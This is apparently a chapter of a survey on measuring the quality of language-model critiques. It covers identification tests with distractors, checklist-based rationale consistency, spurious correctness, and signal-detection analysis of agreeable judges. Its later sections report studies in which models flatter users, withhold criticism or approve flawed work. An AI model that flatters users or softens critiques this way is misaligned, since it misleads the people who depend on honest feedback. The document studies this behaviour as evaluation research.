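Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, found a way to remove credit for restatement from a related measure. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) treats that measure as an estimate of mutual information too. It asks how much a review *x* helps a language model to predict a human review *y* of the same paper:

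log Pr(*y* | *x*) − log Pr(*y*)

A review that only summarises the paper gets a positive score, because the human review is about the same paper. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the predicting model a synopsis *z*, which changes the score to log Pr(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log Pr(*y* | *z*). This score measures only what the review adds to the synopsis.

The choice of synopsis changed the ranking of critics. In tests on ICLR papers from 2023, several large models scored above human reviewers when the synopsis was the abstract. When it also included the strengths and weaknesses stated by each paper's authors, human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models were repeating limitations the authors had already admitted, which human reviewers tend to leave out. A proposed change to the identification test, based on the same idea, is to delete purely descriptive sentences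 from each critique before the judge sees it.

Specific but false comments also pass this test, and they are not rare. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested fifteen open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters on pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair differ by one sentence, which contains an error in only one of them. The models saw each note separately, quoted their evidence and said whether the note contained an error. Thirteen of them judged both notes of a pair correctly less than 25% of the time, about what coin flips would achieve. The most common failure was to say that both notes contained an error. On one English test set, the models had quoted the differing sentence from both notes in an average of 38% of these failures.

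In one illustration, the faulty note names *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection and the correct note names *Haemophilus influenzae*. If a critic objects to the named bacterium in each note, a judge could match both comments to their notes by the name alone, even though the objection to the correct note is false. Larger models may object to both notes less often. GPT-5 mini judged both notes correctly in 42% of pairs on the same test set, compared with 24% for the best of the fifteen models.

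False comments are of little use to the people who receive them. In *MARG* (2024), a study of generated reviews of scientific papers, raters called 97% of comments with a major inaccuracy bad. Among accurate comments, they called 57% of the specific ones good, compared with 19% of the others. A high score on the identification test is therefore a good sign mainly when someone has also checked that the comments are true, for example by comparing them with reasons given by human experts.

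A whole critique can also pass the test because of a single detail. If a paragraph names the missing root and then adds four sentences of stock encouragement, the judge will easily match the paragraph to its response, and the four stock sentences will count as specific. Schaus and Ronval tested whole paragraphs, but testing each comment separately would expose the stock sentences.

### Choosing harder distractors

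Random distractors make the test easy, because they usually come from answers of different quality. Suppose that a critic has only *m* stock paragraphs, each of which is apt for an equal share of the class, and always picks the apt one. A perfect judge then has to guess only when a distractor is identical to the right critique, and the expected accuracy is

(*m*/*n*) × [1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ].

Suppose a test asks a judge to match critiques to responses, with five candidates to choose from each time. If every critique were the same stock paragraph, the judge would be right 20% of the time. With two stock paragraphs used equally often, such as "this is correct" and "this contains errors", accuracy would rise to 39%. With eighteen, it would reach 89.5%, almost exactly the accuracy that Schaus and Ronval measured.

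Their grader could have reached that accuracy with templates. The published example has five true-or-false criteria, so a program could turn each of the 32 possible combinations into a fixed paragraph. The example feedback is more specific than that, since it explains how the student lost the root. But the accuracy alone does not show that the rest of the feedback is equally specific.

The test would be more demanding if the distractors came from answers with the same score, and better still if they came from answers that met exactly the same criteria. In the example, three criteria are worth two points each, so two students who scored six out of eight may have made quite different mistakes. If all the candidate answers met the same criteria, the judge can't do better than chance using fixed paragraphs and has to rely on details of the student's own work. Nearly perfect answers need separate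 treatment because there may be little to distinguish them. This version is a proposal, but the grading pipeline already stores the decisions it needs.

The hardest distractor is a critique of a copy of the same response with one error planted in it. Researchers have built such pairs of responses and compared what critics write or decide about each. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made 391 flawed copies of 133 accepted papers, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim, and 540 control copies with harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling. They then compared the reviews of each copy with the reviews of the original on the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. The flaws did not have a significantly greater effect than the harmless changes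 for any of the review systems, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The method did detect a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, but it could miss a review that replaced one complaint about soundness with another.

Newer models detect more flaws. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted one flaw in each of 1,858 descriptions of machine-learning experiments, typically by changing 2% of the text. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared the two versions side by side, it chose the sound one in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs. Scoring each version separately, which is closer to a critic's usual situation, was harder. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score 68.8% of the time, where chance is 50%, and no other model did better. Some of the misses may not be real errors,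 since human checks suggest that about 14% of the pairs contain no clear flaw.

Ebadian and colleagues also examined the reasoning a model gave when it chose correctly in only one of the two orders. They had another model compare the reasoning behind the correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. These choices were rarely lucky guesses with generic reasons. In 85.5% of 8,781 such cases, the reasoning identified the flaw and explained correctly why it mattered. In nearly all the rest, it pointed to the right part of the experiment but gave a different reason.

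None of these studies had a judge match two critiques to two copies of a response, so this version of the identification test is still a proposal. It could use the answer about the seasons that puts the Australian summer in July, along with a copy that says January instead. A critic comments on each copy separately. The judge then sees each copy in turn, with both critiques, and must choose the right critique both times. Guessing would succeed in 25% of trials. The judge should be told which word differs, because otherwise the critic's score could drop when the judge misses the error. If the critic writes "clear and accurate" both times, the judge can only guess. If the critic objects to July in the first copy and to January in the second, the judge can get a perfect score even though the second objection is wrong, so this test also needs a check on whether each comment is true.

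## Comparing a critic's reasons with those of human experts

Comparing a critique with the reasons human experts gave for their verdicts can expose comments that are specific but false, because experts are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The comparison suits critics that choose between two responses, since some human preference datasets record people's reasons as well as their choices.

### Scoring reasons against a checklist

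Wang and colleagues, who defined the seven flaws used to sort reasons, also devised a checklist method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They took 250 comparisons from each of four areas of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two responses to a prompt and explain their preferences in their own words. The areas were general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks.

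First, GPT-5 turns the experts' comments on each pair of responses into a checklist of single points. Its instructions are to keep only concrete problems, merge duplicates, discard contradictory remarks and add no judgements of its own. For instance, it discarded "The response is perfectly helpful" as subjective. Wang and colleagues kept only comparisons with three to seven points, 4.4 on average. They read 93 of the checklists and found them faithful to the original comments.

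Second, the critic compares the same two responses and lists its reasons, most important first, before giving its verdict. Every critic gives the same number of reasons, such as five, so none gains an advantage by listing more.

Third, another model acts as the checker. For each expert point, it finds the critic's best matching reason and scores the match from 0 to 1 by how fully the reason makes the expert's point. A reason gets 0 if it contradicts the expert or is generic, such as a claim that one response is better without explaining why, or that a response is illogical without showing where.

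Each of the critic's reasons can count toward only one expert point, so that a broad reason like "A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit for several. If the reasons and points can be paired in more than one way, the score uses the pairing with the highest total.

Rationale consistency is then the average share of the experts' points that the critic recovers:

*RC* = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ₖ/*n*ₖ

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, *S*ₖ is the total matching score for comparison *k*, and *n*ₖ is the number of expert points for that comparison.

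In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and set a limit of 100. Response A had four short ads ending in hashtags, while Response B had a heading and three ads with emoji. The experts preferred B, and so did o3 and o3-mini, two reasoning models from OpenAI. The table compares the models' reasons with the experts' four points.

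| Expert point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, and B does | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters, and B does not | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Score | 3/4 | 0/4 |

The two models would score equally on a test of verdicts alone. o3-mini's reasons were that B labels each ad, that B's emoji look modern, and that B describes its ads as under 100 characters while A doesn't mention the limit. These reasons refer to features of the two responses, so they are not wholly generic. The last one comes close to a real problem, but o3-mini repeated B's description instead of counting the characters. A's first ad is about 120 characters long with its hashtags and would have fitted the limit without them.

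The method also gives partial credit. In the fan fiction comparison, the experts complained that one story confusingly gave a dragon the name of an existing character, Hinata. On this point, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the story "has a Hinata dragon". The checker gave this 0.25 and found no match for the experts' other two points, so Gemini scored 0.25/3, or 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same verdict and matched all three points.

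Wang and colleagues applied the method to 19 models released over the previous year, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4, which corresponds to fewer than two points on a typical checklist. Models with more accurate verdicts generally had higher consistency, but there were exceptions. For example, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash fell short of Gemini 3 Pro in a similar way.

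The choice of checker made little difference. Scores from Qwen-Plus, a fairly weak model, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger one, agreed almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.983), with a typical difference of 0.006. This shows that critics' average scores are stable, but not that either checker matches individual reasons as a person would. The ranking of critics was also fairly similar (rank correlation 0.85) on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first.

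Rationale consistency ignores any reason a critic gives that matches none of the experts' reasons. A critic with three matches and two false objections therefore scores the same as one with three matches and two sound reasons that the experts didn't give. MetaCritique, an earlier method from *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), addresses this by measuring both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the critic's own claims that are true, and recall is the share of a reference critique's claims that the critic covers. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

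### Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked only at the cases in which a critic's verdict was right. Their measure, spurious correctness, is the share of those cases in which the written reasons miss the real difference between the responses:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with failing reasons / all correct verdicts

In one illustration, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A is comforting and includes a short bulleted list. Response B lectures the person about the amygdala and advises more practice. A critic prefers A because bullets are easier to scan. The verdict is right, but the critic's reason leaves out A's empathy, so the case counts as spurious.

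The checker uses a reference critique to identify the factors that decided the comparison. It then looks for those factors in the critic's reasons and passes or fails the critic's critique as a whole. Vague reasons like "A is more detailed than B" fail. The table shows results for selected off-the-shelf critics on three preference datasets. RRM-32B is built for judging, and the others are general-purpose models.

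| Critic | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
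| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by about four percentage points, while spurious correctness varies tenfold. Models usually gave better reasons when they reasoned before answering, as with the two versions of GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, since its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 rose from 24.9% to 29.5% in thinking mode.

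Gemini 3 Pro's figures are the least trustworthy because it also wrote the reference critiques and did the checking. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of several human annotators into one critique. The other two collections record only which response was better, so Gemini inferred the reasons itself, and it scored best on those two. The researchers compared its checking with human labels and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), but all 53 critiques in that comparison came from Qwen3-14B, so it doesn't show whether Gemini favors critiques that resemble its own. This doubt applies less to the differences among the other companies' models.

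### Why the two measures differ so much

Wang and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro recovers at most about 40% of the experts' points, while Lai and colleagues report that 94% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 have the right reasons. Both can be true because rationale consistency is a much stricter measure. A critic that always found the one flaw that decides the comparison and mentioned nothing else would have zero spurious correctness, but its rationale consistency would be only about 25%, because a typical comparison has 4.4 expert points.

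Rationale consistency also averages over all comparisons, including those in which the critic chose the wrong response, while spurious correctness leaves these out. In addition, a critic limited to five reasons can recover at most 5/7 of a seven-point checklist. Rationale consistency is more relevant when the critique will guide a revision, because any problem the critique misses may survive. Spurious correctness is more relevant when the verdict matters most and the question is whether the critic reached it for a good reason.

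Even two measures of the same kind can give different results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also checked how often correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the critiques with the human annotators' comments. They found flawed critiques in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, about twice the 12% that Lai and colleagues found for the same model. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter critic.

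One likely cause of the gap is that Wang, Wang and colleagues scored the overlap between critiques with F1, which penalises extra points. Suppose an annotator names one core flaw and the critic names that flaw and three others. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4, below the 0.5 cut-off the researchers used when they converted such scores to pass or fail. Because the critique covers the deciding factor, Lai and colleagues' checker would normally pass it.

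The researchers ran a similar comparison on mathematics problems and found that correct answers almost never came with invalid solutions. They attribute the contrast with critiques to the number of possible outcomes. A critic choosing between two responses would be right half the time by guessing, but a wrong method seldom leads to the right number. Unlike correct verdicts, wrong ones nearly always came with flawed critiques.

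Planting an error lets researchers test a critic's reasons without relying on anyone's opinion of what mattered. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 pairs of answers in which GPT-4o had put one error into the worse answer. The error was an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overstated claim or a missing essential condition. Seven models then judged the pairs and explained each verdict in two to four sentences. For 100 correct verdicts from each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the explanation identified the planted error. Explanations that were generic or named a different error failed. Of the 700 explanations, 622 (89%) passed.

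On a harder subset of pairs that at least one model had misjudged, the share ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These numbers are too uncertain to rank the models. The 95% confidence intervals were 11–78% and 75–100%, and judging by the percentages, each model probably contributed about a dozen explanations or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also a stricter checker than the human annotator. The two agreed on 110 of 120 explanations, and Sonnet failed the other ten, which the annotator had accepted. However, the annotator could see Sonnet's labels, which probably raised the agreement.

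The harder subset also shows that measures based only on correct verdicts can make a weak judge look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini gave the right reason for 75% of its correct verdicts, but it was correct so rarely that it got both the verdict and the reason right on only 20% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 77%. Lai and colleagues report the same combined measure for their critics, with scores on HelpSteer3 of 74% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for RRM-32B. This measure is worth checking alongside spurious correctness when choosing between critics.

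### Asking a model whether a critique is good

Asking a capable model directly whether a critique is correct avoids the expense of collecting human reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared this direct method with matching. They labelled 49 critiques from HelpSteer3 by hand as correct or incorrect, then had three models predict the labels. In the direct method, the model saw the prompt, the responses and the critique, and judged whether the critique was correct. In the matching methods, the model extracted the points from the critique and from the human comments and measured their overlap, using either all the points or only the core ones. The table shows how often each method agreed with the labels.

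| Model | Direct judgement | Matching all human points (F1) | Matching core human points (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

Every model was more accurate when it matched core points than when it judged critiques directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 36 critiques judged correctly to 45, and GPT-4o mini from 13 to 36. This is probably because a direct judge has to evaluate the two responses before it can tell whether the critique is right, so it can overlook the same errors as the critic. Matching only requires recognising when two texts make the same point, which even a small model can do. GPT-4o mini's 27% accuracy in direct judgement is well below the 50% expected from chance, so its errors must have been mostly of one kind. It may have approved nearly every critique, but the published results don't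 show this.

The test was small, and it may have favored matching because the human comments were part of the data. If the people labelling the critiques consulted those comments, their labels would agree with them more than independent labels would. Even so, GPT-5 mini's direct judgements were no better than chance, so approval from a model like this is weak evidence that a critique is good.

The question the judge is asked also matters. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations that models wrote for people whose requests were denied under a set of rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. The reason was true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied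 would be refused again.

When Arunkumar V asked language models whether the reasons in such explanations were correct, they passed nearly all of them. This was not necessarily a mistake, since many of the reasons were true but incomplete. A strong judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, and its answers tracked the exact result computed from the rules. Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% would have left the person denied even after acting on them.

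These were explanations of rule-based decisions, but a critique of a response can also be correct without being sufficient. For example, "The last sentence has the wrong month" may be correct about an answer that has three other errors. A judge asked only whether the comment is correct should approve it. Testing whether the critique is sufficient would require checking whether a revision that followed it would fix the answer, or comparing it with a list of the answer's known problems.

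### Sound reasons that the experts did not give

Experts don't list everything, so a critic can get no credit for a good reason in any of these comparisons. It may notice a real problem that the experts missed, or prefer the same response for a different but equally good reason.

In one HelpSteer3 comparison, a user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Response A suggested that the user meant Geoffrey Howe, who might have called himself "mesmerized". One expert pointed out that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped this remark from the checklist as extraneous. When GPT-5 later critiqued the same pair, one of its four reasons was that A had wrongly switched to Howe when the relevant politician was Douglas Hurd. This reason was specific and easy to check, but it matched nothing on the checklist.

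The extra reason did not lower GPT-5's score in this case, because the model's other three reasons covered the whole checklist and rationale consistency doesn't penalise extra reasons, except that each takes up one of the critic's limited places. The objection is more serious for F1, where every extra sound reason lowers precision, and for tests with planted errors, where an explanation fails if it describes an error other than the planted one, even a real one.

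Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but argue that this seldom matters because strong models have low spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, the reasons given by GPT-5-thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the comparison for only 12% and 16% of their correct verdicts, even though both models come from different companies than the model that wrote the reference critiques. Sound but unlisted reasons can't account for more than those percentages for these two critics. The argument is weaker for the two collections without human comments, where agreement may partly reflect what language models have in common. Some of the weaker critics' failures could also be sound reasons that the reference critiques omit, though it would be surprising if weak critics were especially good at finding sound reasons that strong ones overlook.

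The objection is stronger against the low scores for rationale consistency, since even the best critics missed about 60% of the experts' points. Each checklist combines several people's comments, so one expert working alone would probably miss some of them too. Scoring a new group of experts against the same checklists would show how much of the gap between 0.4 and 1 comes from the critics' failings and how much from ordinary differences in what people choose to mention.

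An easier safeguard is to read a sample of the reasons that matched nothing on the checklist. If most are false, trivial or generic, the low score is fair. If many are sound, the checklist is incomplete, and the evaluator can add them and score every critic again.

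## Why critics approve of flawed responses

Suppose a critic calls an answer "clear and accurate" even though it puts the Australian summer in July. The critic may have failed to detect the mistake. It may have detected the mistake but not mentioned it because training had rewarded it for pleasing people. Or it may have had only weak evidence of a mistake, so approval was less risky than an objection that might be wrong. Here, "detect" means that the mistake affects the model's internal activity enough to inform a verdict, which doesn't imply awareness.

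The comment reads the same under all three explanations, but they predict different results when the conditions change. The table shows what each one predicts alone, though more than one may apply to a real critic.

| Change | Failure to detect | Wish to please | Safer bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that a stranger wrote the answer | No change | More criticism | No change |
| The instructions say that a missed error is worse than a false alarm | More objections, but to sound and flawed answers alike | Little change | More objections, especially to flawed answers |
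| The critic has to choose between the answer and a corrected copy | Picks at random | Usually picks the corrected copy | Picks the corrected copy more often than not |

Signal detection theory offers a way to put numbers on part of this. It separates a critic's sensitivity, or how well it distinguishes flawed responses from sound ones, from its criterion, or how much evidence it requires before it objects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of how models decide when to act, gives the standard formulas. If a critic objects to a share *H* of flawed responses and a share *F* of sound ones, then

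sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is low when a critic fails to detect flaws and 0 when it objects at random. A positive criterion means the critic is biased toward approving. The criterion can rise because the critic tends to please people or because approving is the safer guess, and it takes an experiment to tell these causes apart.

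### Failure to detect

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then acted as critics, judging whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it gave wrong advice or referred to code that the student hadn't written. Most of the critics approved over 96% of the valid feedback (their true positive rate) but recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback (their true negative rate). Jain and colleagues call this imbalance agreeableness bias, but the term doesn't identify its cause.

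Approval from such a critic means little. Suppose it reviews 1,000 items, of which 700 are valid, and it approves 96% of the valid items and rejects 25% of the invalid ones. It then approves 672 valid items and 225 invalid ones, so 75% of the approved items are valid, compared with 70% of all items. Rejection is more informative, since 75 of the 103 rejected items (73%) are invalid.

The figures change when invalid items are rare. If only 75 of the 1,000 items are invalid, as in Jain and colleagues' data, the same critic rejects 37 valid items and about 19 invalid ones, so two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. Its verdicts are right about 91% of the time, while a critic that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

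An evaluator who knows a critic's two rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening:

true share of valid items = (approval rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

In the first example this gives (0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), or 0.147/0.21, which is the correct 70%. But because the denominator is small, an error of two percentage points in the approval rate changes the corrected figure by almost ten.

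The low true negative rates come partly from poor detection and partly from reluctance to object. In signal detection theory, a critic that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback has a sensitivity of 1.08 and a criterion of 1.21. If the theory's assumptions hold (the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for valid and invalid items), this critic would pick the valid item from a random valid and invalid pair about 78% of the time. With a neutral criterion, it would reject about 70% of the invalid feedback, but also about 30% of the valid feedback.

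Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate of the 14 critics (53.5%) and the lowest true positive rate (83.8%). These rates imply a sensitivity of 1.07 and a criterion of 0.45. So Gemini was no better than the critic in the example at distinguishing valid from invalid feedback. It only objected more often.

All 14 critics missed the same 26% of the invalid items, and only 2% were caught by all 14. This suggests that the critics failed to detect some flaws, but doesn't prove it. The prompt told them that the feedback came from a teaching assistant, so some may have deferred to the supposed author, even though the prompt also warned that the feedback might be invalid. Jain and colleagues did not vary the attribution to test this.

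Omissions in a response may be harder to detect than errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave models the correct answers to trivia questions and had them grade other answers. GPT-4 rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. Llama-3 70B rejected 97% and 23%, respectively.

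Access to a model's internals allows a more direct test. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. Before a model answers, it scores each possible next word. YES always scored higher than NO, but when a valid conclusion was paired at random with an invalid one, the gap was larger for the valid one 89% of the time. The scores therefore contained information about validity that the answers didn't show. Counting an answer as YES only when the gap exceeded a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%.

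The same test can show that a model has detected nothing. When the task was to track an ant's position over a long series of moves, neither the gap nor a classifier trained on the model's internal activity did much better than chance. Larger models were also less prone to always answering YES. When restricted to YES or NO, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions got 92% and 94% of the logic problems right, respectively.

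These were one-word verdicts, and a model that can rank conclusions may still be unable to explain what is wrong with one. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used classifiers to detect signs of error in the internal activity of nine models, even when the models expressed high confidence in faulty reasoning. Replacing that activity with activity from correct reasoning made the output incoherent instead of repairing it, so a model can't necessarily use an error signal that researchers can detect.

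### High scores for rejected papers

Scores can be too high on average and still be informative. Fichtl and colleagues counted stock phrases in reviews of 50 ICLR papers and also compared the scores out of 10 that models and people gave.

| Reviewer | Mean score | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Gap | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | – |
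| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

GPT-5 gave rejected papers a higher average score than human reviewers gave accepted ones. Still, the gap between its scores for accepted and rejected papers was more than half as large as the gap in human scores. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores influenced the decisions. Subtracting 2.5 points from every GPT-5 score would remove most of the inflation and leave a useful ranking. Subtracting a constant would not help with Llama or Qwen, because they gave every paper almost the same score.

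GPT-5 probably didn't score generously because it missed problems. Its reviews raised a median of 36 concerns each, compared with 11 in human reviews, and covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential. GPT-5 described problems in its reviews, but they had little effect on its scores. Llama covered 22% of the essential concerns, so poor detection is a more plausible explanation for its scores. The comparison can't show whether GPT-5 scored generously to please authors or for some other reason, since the researchers did not vary who asked for the review.

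### The wish to please

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether it affects feedback. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. Some prompts added "I wrote" or "I really like" the text, and others "I did not write" or "I really dislike" it. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback was more positive than feedback on the same text without the remark. It usually was when the user claimed to have written or to like the text, and feedback became more negative when the user disliked it. Because the text stayed the same, a failure to detect flaws can't explain the difference. However, the study measured overall positivity, and a warmer comment may still name every flaw.

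Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the data used to train assistants. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, then calculated which features predicted the response that people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful responses, so training on these preferences rewards both agreement and truthfulness.

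Newer models behave similarly when people describe their own conduct. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first commented on each post as an account of an unnamed narrator's actions, then replied to it as a message from the user. In one post, a juror had recognised the defendant as an old enemy, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when it evaluated the narrator, but told the juror more mildly that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial and that jurors are expected to be impartial.

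When addressing the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 28% of its critical judgements, GPT-5 withheld 41% and Llama-3.3-70B withheld 46%. Shifts in the other direction were rare. The models may have withheld some of this criticism because nobody had asked for it, since the first prompt requested an evaluation and the second contained only the post.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the user's message the same and adding information about the user's mood. Most models became less critical, especially when the user was lonely or distressed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy rate rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. The models often avoided evaluating what the user had done rather than endorsing it. Such a reply would fit many other posts, so sycophancy can produce generic comments as well as false praise.

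Language models seem to flatter an author more when the author is the person they are addressing. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) presented short narratives as written by a person, as written by a language model, or with no stated author. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the narratives slightly more when they had a stated author, by less than 1%, while DeepSeek Reasoner, Mistral and Grok 2 agreed slightly less. The stated author was always a third party, never the user. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which conversational feedback from a user triggered more sycophancy than the same kind of exchange set as an evaluation task. A critic that grades anonymous answers in bulk may therefore be less prone to flattery than a chatbot responding to a user's own essay.

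Tests of sycophancy are sensitive to wording. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. Many recent models agreed less with the leading question "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral "Is Luna the better choice?" But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A critic that passes one sycophancy test may fail another that differs by a few words, so it is worth testing critics with authorship stated in several ways.

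Praise in a critique can be politeness rather than approval. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, quotes a model that responded to a student's wrong answer with "Good work", followed by a reminder that a complete answer has to address every part of the question. The praise may be harmless encouragement, but the reminder fits any incomplete answer and doesn't identify the missing part.

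### Approval as the safer bet

A critic with no wish to please may still approve of a response that it has doubts about. The following rule is a simple model of that choice, not an experimental finding. Suppose that the critic has confidence *q* that a flaw is real. Naming the flaw brings a gain *g* if it is real and a cost *c* if it isn't, while saying nothing brings neither. Naming the flaw pays on average if *qg* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means that

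*q* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

If the penalty for a false criticism equals the reward for a true one, the critic should report a flaw when it estimates a probability above 50% that the flaw is real. If the penalty is three times the reward, this threshold rises to 75%. Penalizing the critic for missing real flaws lowers the threshold, because that penalty counts as part of *g*, the reward for a true criticism.

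The model may also explain why critics make vague complaints. Suppose that a comment such as "some of the details could be more precise" brings a smaller gain *v* if there is a flaw and no loss otherwise, since nobody can refute it. Naming the flaw must now be worth more than the vague comment, which raises the threshold to *c* / (*c* + *g* − *v*). If *c* and *g* are both 1 and *v* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. At 60% confidence, naming the flaw is worth 0.2 on average and the vague comment 0.3. Below the threshold, the vague comment is also better than silence if there is any chance of a flaw.

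Training may have an effect similar to giving a critic values for *c*, *g* and *v*, though nobody sets them explicitly. Human raters, for example, may penalize a false accusation more than a missed flaw, and outcome-only training doesn't penalize vague reasons. The frequency of flaws also matters. If only 7.5% of items are invalid, as in Jain and colleagues' data, a critic needs evidence about 12 times as likely to come from an invalid item as from a valid one to be 50% confident that an item is invalid.

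Critics' behavior in doubtful cases only partly fits the model. Thakur and colleagues estimated how often a judge labels an answer "correct" when it is not applying the right standard. The estimates were 0.69 for GPT-4, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, so these judges tended to approve in doubtful cases. JudgeLM-7B, which was trained for judging, was stricter, at 0.19.

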